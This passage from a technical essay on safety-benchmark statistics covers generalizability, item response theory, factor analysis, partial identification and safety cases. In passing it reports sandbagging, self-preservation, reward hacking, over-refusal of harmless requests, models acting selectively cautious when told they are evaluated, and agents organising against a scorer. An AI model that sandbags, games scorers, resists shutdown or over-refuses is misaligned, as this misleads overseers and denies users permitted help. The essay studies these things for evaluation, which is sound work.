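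The analyst can also treat the three models as fixed. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of the average over all three models and four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreements between the models no longer count as error. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to judgments by those three models. The analyst makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to draw a conclusion about five benchmarks or about a population of benchmarks. Either conclusion can be correct, and the analyst has to state in the report which one it is.

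Reliability also depends on whether the scores are used to rank models or to compare them with a threshold. If every model does worse on a hard benchmark by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the unsafe rates change and some may cross a limit that matters for release. Analysts therefore use one coefficient for rankings and another for absolute scores. The second can never be higher than the first.

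### Hardy and colleagues' study of 22 agent benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, and 13 from the Harbor Index collection. The nine provided most of the data, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models at 1,117 tasks, using 13 scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Many combinations were missing, but nine of the models appeared on every benchmark, which let the researchers separate a model's general strength from its strength on one benchmark.

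They fitted a hierarchical model of whether each attempt succeeded. It divides the variation in the log-odds of success among models, benchmarks, tasks, scaffolds and their interactions. An interaction between benchmark and model, for example, means that some models do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark. The estimates for the nine benchmarks were as follows.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation in log-odds | Effect on model rankings under shared conditions |
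|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | None |
| Task within benchmark | 2.41 | None |
| Task and scaffold | 1.03 | None |
| Task and model | 0.88 | Adds error |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | None |
| Model | 0.78 | The difference to be measured |
| Benchmark and scaffold | 0.69 | None |
| Benchmark, model and scaffold | 0.55 | Adds error |
| Benchmark and model | 0.52 | Adds error |
| Model and scaffold | 0.36 | Adds error |

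Let V stand for a variance, with M for model, B for benchmark, S for scaffold, T for task and e for the remaining noise. If the evaluation uses b benchmarks, t tasks on each and s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

R = V_M / [V_M + V_BM/b + V_MS/s + V_BMS/(bs) + V_TM/(bt) + V_e/(bts)].

A value of 1 would mean that the estimated differences between models contain no error from the choice of conditions. As the number of tasks grows, the last two terms in the denominator shrink to zero and the others stay as they are. The reliability therefore has a ceiling of

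V_M / [V_M + V_BM/b + V_MS/s + V_BMS/(bs)].

Putting the table's estimates into this expression with one scaffold gives a ceiling of about 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine. Hardy and colleagues' full analysis gives a similar result: spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They also analysed each benchmark separately and found that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

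The full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000 to run. A selection of about 14 tasks per benchmark is projected to cost about $8,100 and still reach a reliability of about 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues then tested whether their estimates carried over to four benchmarks left out of the analysis: BFCL v4, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench Core. Two of these overlapped with benchmarks in the original nine, so for each of those two they removed the overlapping benchmark and re-estimated the model effects before comparing. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

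The estimated model effects had an average τ of 0.789 with the four excluded benchmarks, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of scores. Ignoring ties, the estimated effects put about 89 percent of pairs of models in the right order, and the simple average about 73 percent. The estimated effects did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the 95 percent interval for the improvement included zero in all four. Combining the four benchmarks, with 52 observations, and adjusting for differences between benchmarks and leaderboards gave 0.632 for the estimated effects and 0.430 for the simple average.

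This is evidence that results on a sample of benchmarks can carry over to others. But the benchmarks mostly measure capability, such as writing software, browsing the web and reproducing scientific results. A model's willingness to help with a harmful request may vary between benchmarks in a different way. The test also looked at how models rank, while a team deciding whether to release one model usually needs to know its unsafe rate.

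The largest source of variation in the table is the benchmark itself. It drops out of the ranking formula because a hard benchmark is hard for every model, but it still affects predictions of a single model's score. The variance between benchmarks is about 22 times the variance from the interaction of benchmark and model, so an evaluator could know which of two models would do better on a new benchmark and still have little idea how well either would do. Hardy and colleagues estimated that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability near zero on several.

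The study also gives reason to doubt that benchmarks are interchangeable. When the researchers removed one benchmark at a time, the reliability of rankings fell much more without CORE-Bench Hard than without any other benchmark. They say these checks do not show that the model can predict "an arbitrary future benchmark with no shared structure."

### How little five benchmarks reveal about the spread

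One objection to the prediction interval is that five benchmarks are too few to estimate the between-benchmark variance with much precision. In the example, the estimated standard deviation is 0.65, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.39 to 1.88. The range for a sixth benchmark would be about 1.5 to 7.5 percent if the true value were 0.39, and about 0.1 to 66 percent if it were 1.88. Kishore's simulated study has the same problem. With only three models, the interval for the variance in how severely they grade runs from 0.020 to 4.136, a factor of about 200.

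This uncertainty can change a decision. The company in the earlier example will release its model only if the chance of an intolerable unsafe rate on the omitted benchmark is below 10 percent. If any rate above 10 percent is intolerable, the calculation with the t distribution puts that chance at about 9 percent, so the company would release the model. With a standard deviation of 0.39 the chance is about 0.4 percent, but with 1.88 it is about 29 percent, and the company would not release it.

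The t distribution accounts for an unknown standard deviation, but a Bayesian would get the same interval only with one particular prior. Other priors can give quite different answers when there are few benchmarks. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton illustrate a prior's influence with a simulation of two models on three tasks. Model B was truly better on the first task, which had 200 questions, and the models were equal on the other two. Resampling the data gave an interval for the average difference that included zero. A hierarchical model correctly favoured B, with an interval that excluded zero. But its prior for each model carried the weight of about 4,000 earlier answers, with success rates of 52.5 percent for B and 50 percent for A. Much of the conclusion therefore came from the prior, which helps if the earlier information is sound but misleads otherwise.

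One option is to base the prior on other data. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for a trial by the evaluation group METR. It uses past collections of studies, including 276 meta-analyses from the Cochrane medical database, to estimate how much results usually vary between studies, and turns that estimate into a prior. Evaluators could do the same with past safety benchmarks.

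They would have to choose the past benchmarks carefully. Hardy and colleagues estimated a spread of 2.45, but if the spread were that large, five benchmarks would have a standard deviation of 0.65 or less only about 1 percent of the time. Agent tasks probably differ in difficulty far more than the five safety benchmarks in the example do. A better source would be many safety benchmarks run on the same models. Running more models on the same few benchmarks would help less. Kaiyom and colleagues ran their suite on 24 models, but it contained only five benchmarks, and treating the results as 24 separate samples of benchmarks would repeat the mistake that Clark described.

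Until better data exist, a team can at least report the range under several plausible priors. If the decision is the same under all of them, the choice of prior matters little. If it changes, as it would for the company in the example, the reader should know that the five results did not settle the question.

### Which population the benchmarks represent

The other main objection is that nobody has defined the population. A pollster can say which voters a sample represents, and may even have a list of them, but there is no list of all possible safety benchmarks, and it is unclear what would belong on one. It might include every benchmark researchers have published, every one a competent team could build, or every situation in which the model could cause harm. These populations could have very different averages and spreads, and evaluators seldom choose benchmarks at random from any of them.

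Even an apparently clear population can be hard to define. Kishore warns that different wordings of a grading instruction inflate the error if they change what the grader looks for, and hide it if they are nearly identical. Similarly, five benchmarks that reuse many of the same prompts would probably give similar results and a reassuringly narrow interval. Adding a test of a very different hazard would widen the interval, even though the model had not changed.

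Defenders of the view can reply that everyone who applies a result beyond the suite assumes some population, and that stating the assumption lets others challenge it. A team might define its universe of generalization as all English-language benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests in a single exchange. A critic could then object that the five benchmarks all came from the same source, or that users will write in other languages. Gaikwad's translated prompts would clearly fall outside this universe, so nobody could use the interval to predict the results on them. Hardy and colleagues state their own scope, treating their benchmarks as draws from contemporary agent evaluations and noting that extending a result to similar tasks does not show that it covers all real-world uses.

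Declaring a universe also lets the team account for known differences between benchmarks. Suppose an omitted benchmark tests long conversations, and earlier evidence suggests that models are less safe in them. That benchmark is not exchangeable with five tests of single replies, so neither the 1/6 rule nor the prediction interval applies to it. If the suite contained several benchmarks of each kind, the team could assume exchangeability within each kind and use a hierarchical model with two groups. With only five benchmarks in total, the groups would be tiny and the intervals even wider.

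The reply turns a vague claim that the results generalise into one that others can check. Another team could run several new benchmarks from the declared universe and see how often the results fall within their prediction intervals. If far fewer than 95 percent do, the declared universe, the assumption of exchangeability or the model of the spread is wrong. The reply still does not make the chosen benchmarks representative, and it does not help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

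## The view that shared traits link tested and untested benchmarks

The prediction interval for a sixth benchmark does not account for what that benchmark tests. Evaluators usually know more, because they can read the omitted benchmark's items and may have other models' results on it. If models that refuse the requests in one benchmark nearly always refuse those in another, a team that ran only the first can reasonably expect a similar result on the second. On this view, many safety benchmarks measure the same few latent traits, and omitting one loses little information when the rest of the suite already measures its traits.

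Some of the strongest evidence for a single shared trait comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattering users, deceiving them and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and 95.3 percent of the correlations between behaviours were positive. A single dimension accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation in scores, against a cut-off of about 14 percent for random data of the same size. Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score "might also predict performance on novel, untested behaviours". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in capability benchmarks, with one factor explaining 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

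### Item response theory

To turn such a pattern into a prediction, researchers need a model of how a trait affects responses. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, treats each AI model as a test-taker and each safe response as a correct answer. In its two-parameter version, the probability that model m responds safely to item j is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))).

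Here θₘ is the model's level of the trait. The difficulty bⱼ is the trait level at which a safe response is 50 percent likely, and the discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply the probability rises around that level. For an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, raising θ from 0 to 2 raises the probability of a safe response from 18 to 82 percent. With discrimination 0.3, the same change raises it only from 43 to 57 percent.

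Researchers estimate the traits and the item parameters together, from a table of which models responded safely to which items. They can then predict a result that nobody has measured. If an omitted benchmark has n items that measure the same trait, and other models' responses have already fixed the items' difficulty and discrimination, the expected unsafe rate is

1 − (1/n) Σⱼ 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

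The trait θ now serves as φ, the shared quantity that connects tested and untested benchmarks. The prediction requires results from other models on the omitted benchmark, so the method suits an existing benchmark that nobody ran on the team's own model. It can't be used for a benchmark that nobody has built, because there are no difficulties to put into the formula.

Trait estimates can also separate models with similar scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 77 models on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile dialogues. Of these models, 67 responded safely more than 95 percent of the time, but their estimated trait values (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On a harder item, with a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1, the lowest of the 67 would respond safely 14 percent of the time and the highest 96 percent.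 Similar scores on an easy benchmark may therefore hide a large difference on a harder one that a team left out. The highest estimates are uncertain, though, because a model that passes 999 of 1,000 items has only one failure, so there is little data for estimating its trait value.

### Factor analysis

The two-parameter formula assumes a single trait. Factor analysis is a way to find out how many traits a set of benchmarks needs. It starts from the correlations between benchmarks across models, and explains each model's score on a benchmark as a weighted sum of a few traits plus a remainder. With two traits f₁ and f₂, model m's standardised score on benchmark k is

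zₘₖ = λₖ₁f₁ₘ + λₖ₂f₂ₘ + eₘₖ.

The weights λ are called loadings. With only one trait, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. Each benchmark's remainder e contains measurement noise and anything specific to that benchmark, which no other benchmark in the analysis can predict.

Analysts must decide how many factors to keep. Under a common rule, parallel analysis, they keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor usually does in random data of the same size. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that principal components mix variation that benchmarks share with variation peculiar to each one, while factor analysis separates the two. Only the shared variation is useful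 for predicting an omitted benchmark.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied both methods to eight safety benchmarks. They collected one response per item from up to 192 models, and kept 5,067 items after removing those that no model answered or on which every model got the same score. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight trait estimates. The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining item.

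With thousands of items and so few models, an ordinary fit is unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added priors that pull extreme item parameters towards typical values. To test this, they split the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half. Those items kept 76 percent of their discrimination in the other half with the priors, compared with 38 percent without them.

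One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between models, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent. The three-factor solution groups the benchmarks as follows.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
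| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual literary styles | Language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | Text-similarity measure |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases |
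| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health-related requests | Matching set phrases |

Refusal strictness is a tendency to refuse requests whether or not they deserve it. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The refusal strictness factor correlates with contextual harm (0.65) but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

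Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that no single safety ability can summarise the suite. A model can raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind, and the average doesn't show that the model has become less useful. They are less sure how many factors there are, but treat "at least two" as the firm result. In a separate fit to the individual items, two dimensions did best on one criterion, while another criterion improved sharply up to three. They say the factor names summarise the loadings and still need validation.

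The factors also correspond to the scoring methods. Language models score all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, phrase matching scores both contextual-harm benchmarks, and neither truthfulness benchmark uses a language model as its judge. Some of what looks like a trait may therefore come from the scorers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* combined the prompts of five safety benchmarks with each benchmark's scorer and found that the choice of scorer caused more variation than the choice of prompts. Rescoring all eight sets of responses with one scorer would show how many of the three factors remain.

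### What a correlation is worth

Suppose a team has run benchmark X on its model but not benchmark Y, and that the two have a correlation of ρ across other models. Measure each result in standard deviations from the average model. The best linear prediction for Y is then ρ times the result on X, and the variance around that prediction is 1 − ρ². The share of the original spread that remains is

√(1 − ρ²).

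When two benchmarks correlate at 0.89, predicting scores on one from scores on the other still leaves 46 percent of the standard deviation, which is a lot for benchmarks that look like near-duplicates. Reducing this to 10 percent would take a correlation of 0.995.

The implication for an unsafe rate depends on how much models differ. Suppose other models' unsafe rates on the omitted benchmark centre on 5 percent, and their log-odds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The team's model scored exactly average on the tested benchmark.

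| What the team knows and what it left out | Correlation | Spread left | 95% range for the omitted unsafe rate | Chance of a rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran HarmBench, omitted SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 0.46 | 2 to 11% | 5% |
| Ran AdvBench, omitted Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1 to 21% | 18% |
| Measured refusal strictness, omitted truthfulness | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.7 to 27% | 23% |

The company in the earlier example needs the chance in the last column to be below 10 percent, so it would release its model in the first case but not in the other two. It loses little information by omitting a near-duplicate benchmark, but if it omits the only test of a trait, it learns almost nothing about that trait. Extra refusal tests would not help with the last row, since they would only measure refusal strictness more precisely.

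Even in the last row, the company has a rough forecast, but it comes from other models' results on the omitted benchmark rather than the company's own suite. If no model has been tested on the benchmark, both the correlation and the average of 5 percent are unknown.

Negative correlations also help predict scores on untested benchmarks. A model one standard deviation stricter than average on HarmBench should be roughly 0.7 standard deviations worse than average on OR-Bench-Hard. Assuming exchangeability would rule out this kind of inference. Even when two factors are uncorrelated, individual benchmarks from them can be correlated. For example, AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, although knowing a model's score on one still leaves 83 percent of the spread in the other.

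### Traits that the suite does not measure

Factor analysis can find only the traits that its benchmarks measure. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had left out TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, the truthfulness factor would probably have disappeared, and the other two might well have explained more than 77 percent of the remaining variance. A high share of explained variance is therefore no evidence that a suite covers the hazards that matter. For example, none of the eight benchmarks tests whether an agent cheats on its task, so the three factors are a poor basis for predicting results on an omitted benchmark like Gray Swan's Reward Hacking.

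Even Petrova and Burden's much wider set of behaviours includes some that their general dimension barely predicts. Strategic deception has a loading of 0.96 on that dimension, so a model's general score leaves about 27 percent of the spread in deception scores unexplained. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, has a loading of 0.23, which leaves 97 percent unexplained. Self-preservation has a loading of −0.11, which leaves 99 percent. Sandbagging and self-preservation both matter a great deal for safety, and a team that inferred them from the general score would be almost guessing. Nearly all the models scored well on the sandbagging test, which may partly explain its low loading, since scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with others.

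Hazards that no past model has shown are a related gap that is harder to fill, because factor analysis works from differences between models and these hazards create none. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to drop every item on which all the models scored the same. If the next model is the first to fail such items, factors estimated from earlier models will not have predicted the failures.

Supporters of the trait view can treat the list of known factors as possibly incomplete and test it by running each new benchmark on many models and checking whether the existing factors already account for the results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend this check. If new benchmarks kept fitting the old factors, a team would have some reason to expect the same of the next one, but the evidence would be weaker than it seemed if the same few groups had written the benchmarks in the same few formats.

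### Patterns that fail for a new model

The correlations come from existing models, but the team wants to apply them to a new one. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tried something similar with capability benchmarks. It used weaker models to learn which questions best predict a full score, then tested the predictions on the strongest 30 percent of models. All but one of the methods that relied on learned patterns did worse than averaging scores on a random sample of questions.

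The cause of a correlation affects how long it will last. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the behaviours they tested may go together only because developers apply similar training to all of them. A developer that trained differently could break the link. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, shifted one trait at a time in three models and measured the effect on 23 other traits. Fine-tuning a model to be more cooperative also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on their scale. The side effects of fine-tuning on example answers were more consistent across models than across training methods. They correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training on other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning aimed at the same traits.

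The shared trait may also be partly general capability. Petrova and Burden's general score correlates at 0.72 with an index of capability, and *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. Zhu found that the main factor in 12 capability benchmarks tracks release date, which accounts for about half of its variation. Because newer models do better at most things, even unrelated benchmarks can correlate. The correlation can reverse when the ability being tested is dangerous. On the biology section of WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon, Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe, so a more capable model would be expected to do worse.

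The models in these studies are not independent either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and warn that many are modified copies of a few base models, which makes estimates look more precise than they are. Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC is based on 134 models. If those models were independent, its 95 percent interval would be about 0.46 to 0.68. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent models, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.78, and predicting scores on one benchmark from the other would leave between 63 and 96 percent of their standard deviation unexplained.

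Evaluators can partly check whether a new model fits the old pattern. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a model's responses are given its estimated trait level, as when it fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 80 percent of the selectively cautious runs but only 35 percent of the uniformly cautious ones. Comparing each model with its own earlier trait estimate identified most of the runs that the statistic missed, but a new model has no earlier estimate to compare. A model that fits the pattern on the tested items could also still depart from it on the omitted ones.

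### One label, several traits

To apply this to a benchmark that no model has been run on, a team has to judge from its description which traits it measures, and descriptions are an unreliable guide. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread over all three factors. A team that had run HarmBench and saw Do-Not-Answer described as another refusal test could easily expect the two to have a correlation near 0.89, when the actual correlation is much lower.

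Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same problem inside a single benchmark. They tested whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, the suite of five benchmarks described earlier. On three of the four relevant benchmarks, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench, whose items are direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A formula with a separate trait for each type predicted held-out responses clearly better than the best single-trait formula, with an error (log-loss) of 0.258 against 0.322.

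The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. By the square-root formula, a team that ran the other two types and left out the copyright items would still face 80 to 89 percent of the original spread. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text, and much less on how readily it refuses. Separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions after they removed the copyright items, though by less. They limit these findings to the 81 models they examined and to HELM's scoring of HarmBench.

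Capability benchmarks have a similar labeling problem. When Hardy, Reuel and colleagues randomly shuffled items among six benchmarks, flexible factor models still fitted the data well. This suggests that the official groupings only partly match how results vary together.

Defenders of the trait view can reply that these studies found the mismatches by using the methods the view recommends. A team that chooses benchmarks by their loadings can avoid paying for five tests of one trait while missing another. This reply works well for benchmarks that already have results from many models. Running a new benchmark on a few dozen existing models would give a first estimate of its loadings, but by then someone has built the benchmark, and also running it on the team's own model would usually cost little more.

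## The view that omissions call for bounds and argument, not an estimate

To estimate a model's result on an omitted benchmark, a team needs either a sample of comparable benchmarks or other models' results on the omitted one. For some hazards it has neither. Evaluators could not have estimated from any suite of earlier benchmarks how likely a thousand agents were to organise against a scorer, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. On this view, a team facing such a gap should work out the range of results that the evidence allows, state which assumptions would narrow the range, and argue openly about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than put a single probability on the gap.

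When nothing links an omitted benchmark to the tested ones, a precise probability for its result mostly reflects the analyst's starting assumption. For example, a company might release its model only if the probability of an unsafe rate above 10 percent on the omitted benchmark is below 10 percent. An analyst who assumes every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely will put that probability at 90 percent. One who starts with a beta distribution averaging 4 percent (α = 1, β = 24) will put it at 8 percent. The company would release the model on the second analyst's advice but not on the first's, and no result from the suite could show which starting assumption was right.

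The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of precision "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data (*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, 2026). One form is "wishful extrapolation", which uses untenable assumptions to extend a result to unobserved cases. In a speech the same year (*Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition*), he argued that false certainty leads people to plan for a hypothetical world, undervalue research that would improve their knowledge, and overlook strategies for coping with uncertainty. An evaluation team that reports a confident 8 percent may remove the main reason for building the missing test.

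### Partial identification

Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size because the data are of the wrong kind. Omitting a benchmark creates an identification problem, so collecting more data on the included benchmarks does not solve it.

Analysts used to treat a quantity as either identified or not. Under partial identification, they report the range of values compatible with the data and with assumptions they can defend, even if that range does not shrink to a point. Suppose the five benchmarks in the running example represent 80 percent of the ways people will use the model, and that the 4 percent unsafe rate holds there. If x is the unsafe rate in the other 20 percent, then

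overall rate = 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × x = 3.2% + 0.2x.

Since x could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the overall rate lies between 3.2 and 23.2 percent. The width of this range, 20 percentage points, equals the untested share of use. Manski derives the same result for surveys that some people do not answer. Each further assumption about the untested part narrows the range.

| Assumption about the untested 20 percent | Its unsafe rate | Overall unsafe rate |
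|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 3.2 to 23.2% |
| At most half the responses are unsafe | 0 to 50% | 3.2 to 13.2% |
| At most three times worse than the tested part | 0 to 12% | 3.2 to 5.6% |
| At least as bad as the tested part, but at most three times worse | 4 to 12% | 4.0 to 5.6% |
| Same as the tested part | 4% | 4.0% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The last row of the table gives a single number only by assuming that the untested part is just like the tested part. Survey analysts make a similar assumption when they treat missing answers as missing at random, and Manski considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. The last row's assumption is the simplest in the table, but Manski sees no good reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

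The limit of three times worse needs evidence too. In this suite, the fourth benchmark's rate of 9 percent is 3.3 times the average of the other four, so a team that had left it out and assumed that limit would have been wrong. A multiple also fails when the tested rate is close to zero. In Gaikwad's study, the rate was zero in English but not in the other languages, so a limit of three times the English rate would have been zero, which is too low.

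These ranges depend on the 4 percent being exact. With the pooled interval of 3.2 to 4.8 percent instead, the range with no assumption about the untested part becomes 2.6 to 23.8 percent, and the range with the limit of three becomes 2.6 to 6.7 percent. Running many more items would remove most of this extra width but none of the original 20 points, which come from the untested part.

A team can also combine ranges from different sources. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records imply survival probabilities of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. Similarly, suppose another team's suite represents 70 percent of the same model's use and has an unsafe rate of 6 percent. Its range for the overall rate is 4.2 to 34.2 percent, which is wider than the first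 team's but has a higher lower limit. The two ranges overlap from 4.2 to 23.2 percent.

The 80 percent figure is itself a strong assumption. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but 0.057 against the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble deliberate attacks. But if the suite represented only half of use, the range without further assumptions would be 2 to 52 percent.

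### When more testing would not help

Rare harms are hard to detect even with a benchmark for them. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests would still occur about 100 times in 10 million, but a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it. Kaur measures how much a test with no unsafe responses should change someone's mind about such a harm.

Suppose the unsafe rate is either p₁, which would be too high, or p₀, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

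Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Evaluators update their beliefs by multiplying the odds that the rate is too high by the likelihood ratio Λ, so a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. With 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44 percent.

The company in the example needs that chance to be below 10 percent. Starting from even odds, it needs a ratio of 1/9, which would take about 4,400 clean prompts. If the two rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it would take about 440,000.

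Kaur calls the most that one result can change the odds, within a given testing budget, its evidential ceiling. Take a budget of N prompts, and suppose the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the rate that would be too high. A clean result can bring the ratio down to τ only if the higher rate is above roughly

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Suppose the acceptable rate of a harm is half the higher rate that evaluators want to rule out. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean responses would not halve the odds that it is the true rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean result on another benchmark of 500 prompts would only lower a 50 percent belief in that rate to 49.9 percent. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks of such rare harms and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm is this rare, since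 the true rates are mostly unmeasured.

The calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent, but prompts written from the same template are not. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the ratio rises from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but related prompts make a clean result weaker evidence, so the true limit is higher than 1.4 in 100,000.

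Common harms require far fewer prompts. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds. A more discriminating test can also replace many prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful response from 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If its attack fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so one failed campaign is as strong evidence as the 4,400 clean prompts. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure the rate for dangerous models, evaluators would have to run the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report this kind of result for them. Evaluators would also have to count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attackers tried.

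### How a safety case handles a gap

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have long had to judge systems they could not test in every condition. One method is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with four components: claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence for those claims, arguments that connect the evidence to the claims, and defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine any of the other three.

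Barrett and colleagues apply the method to kinds of cyberattack that nobody has yet seen, for which there can be no benchmark. In their invented example, the developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It does not claim to know how well the model could carry out such an attack. Three smaller claims support the seven-day limit: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the model down within one day after that. A fourth claim is that each step follows the last without delay.

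The team then looks for defeaters, such as the fact that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, or the possibility that managers under commercial pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. The team can refute a defeater with evidence, or accept it and change the system or the argument. If only a minor doubt remains, the team can record it as a residual risk, which somebody has to assess and accept. The main claim counts as unsupported until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways.

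This procedure can fail on the hazards that make it necessary. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee the attack, but needs some idea of how much harm the attack would do to assess the risk that monitoring fails. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit damage from events that nobody predicted.

Partial identification fits well into a safety case, because every assumption that narrows a range becomes a claim that needs evidence. The conclusion that at most 5.6 percent of responses are unsafe depends on three claims: that the suite represents 80 percent of use, that the unsafe rate there is 4 percent, and that the rate elsewhere is at most three times as high. Gaikwad's translated prompts would be a defeater for the third claim if many users wrote in other languages. If the team could not answer it,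 the upper limit would return to 23.2 percent.

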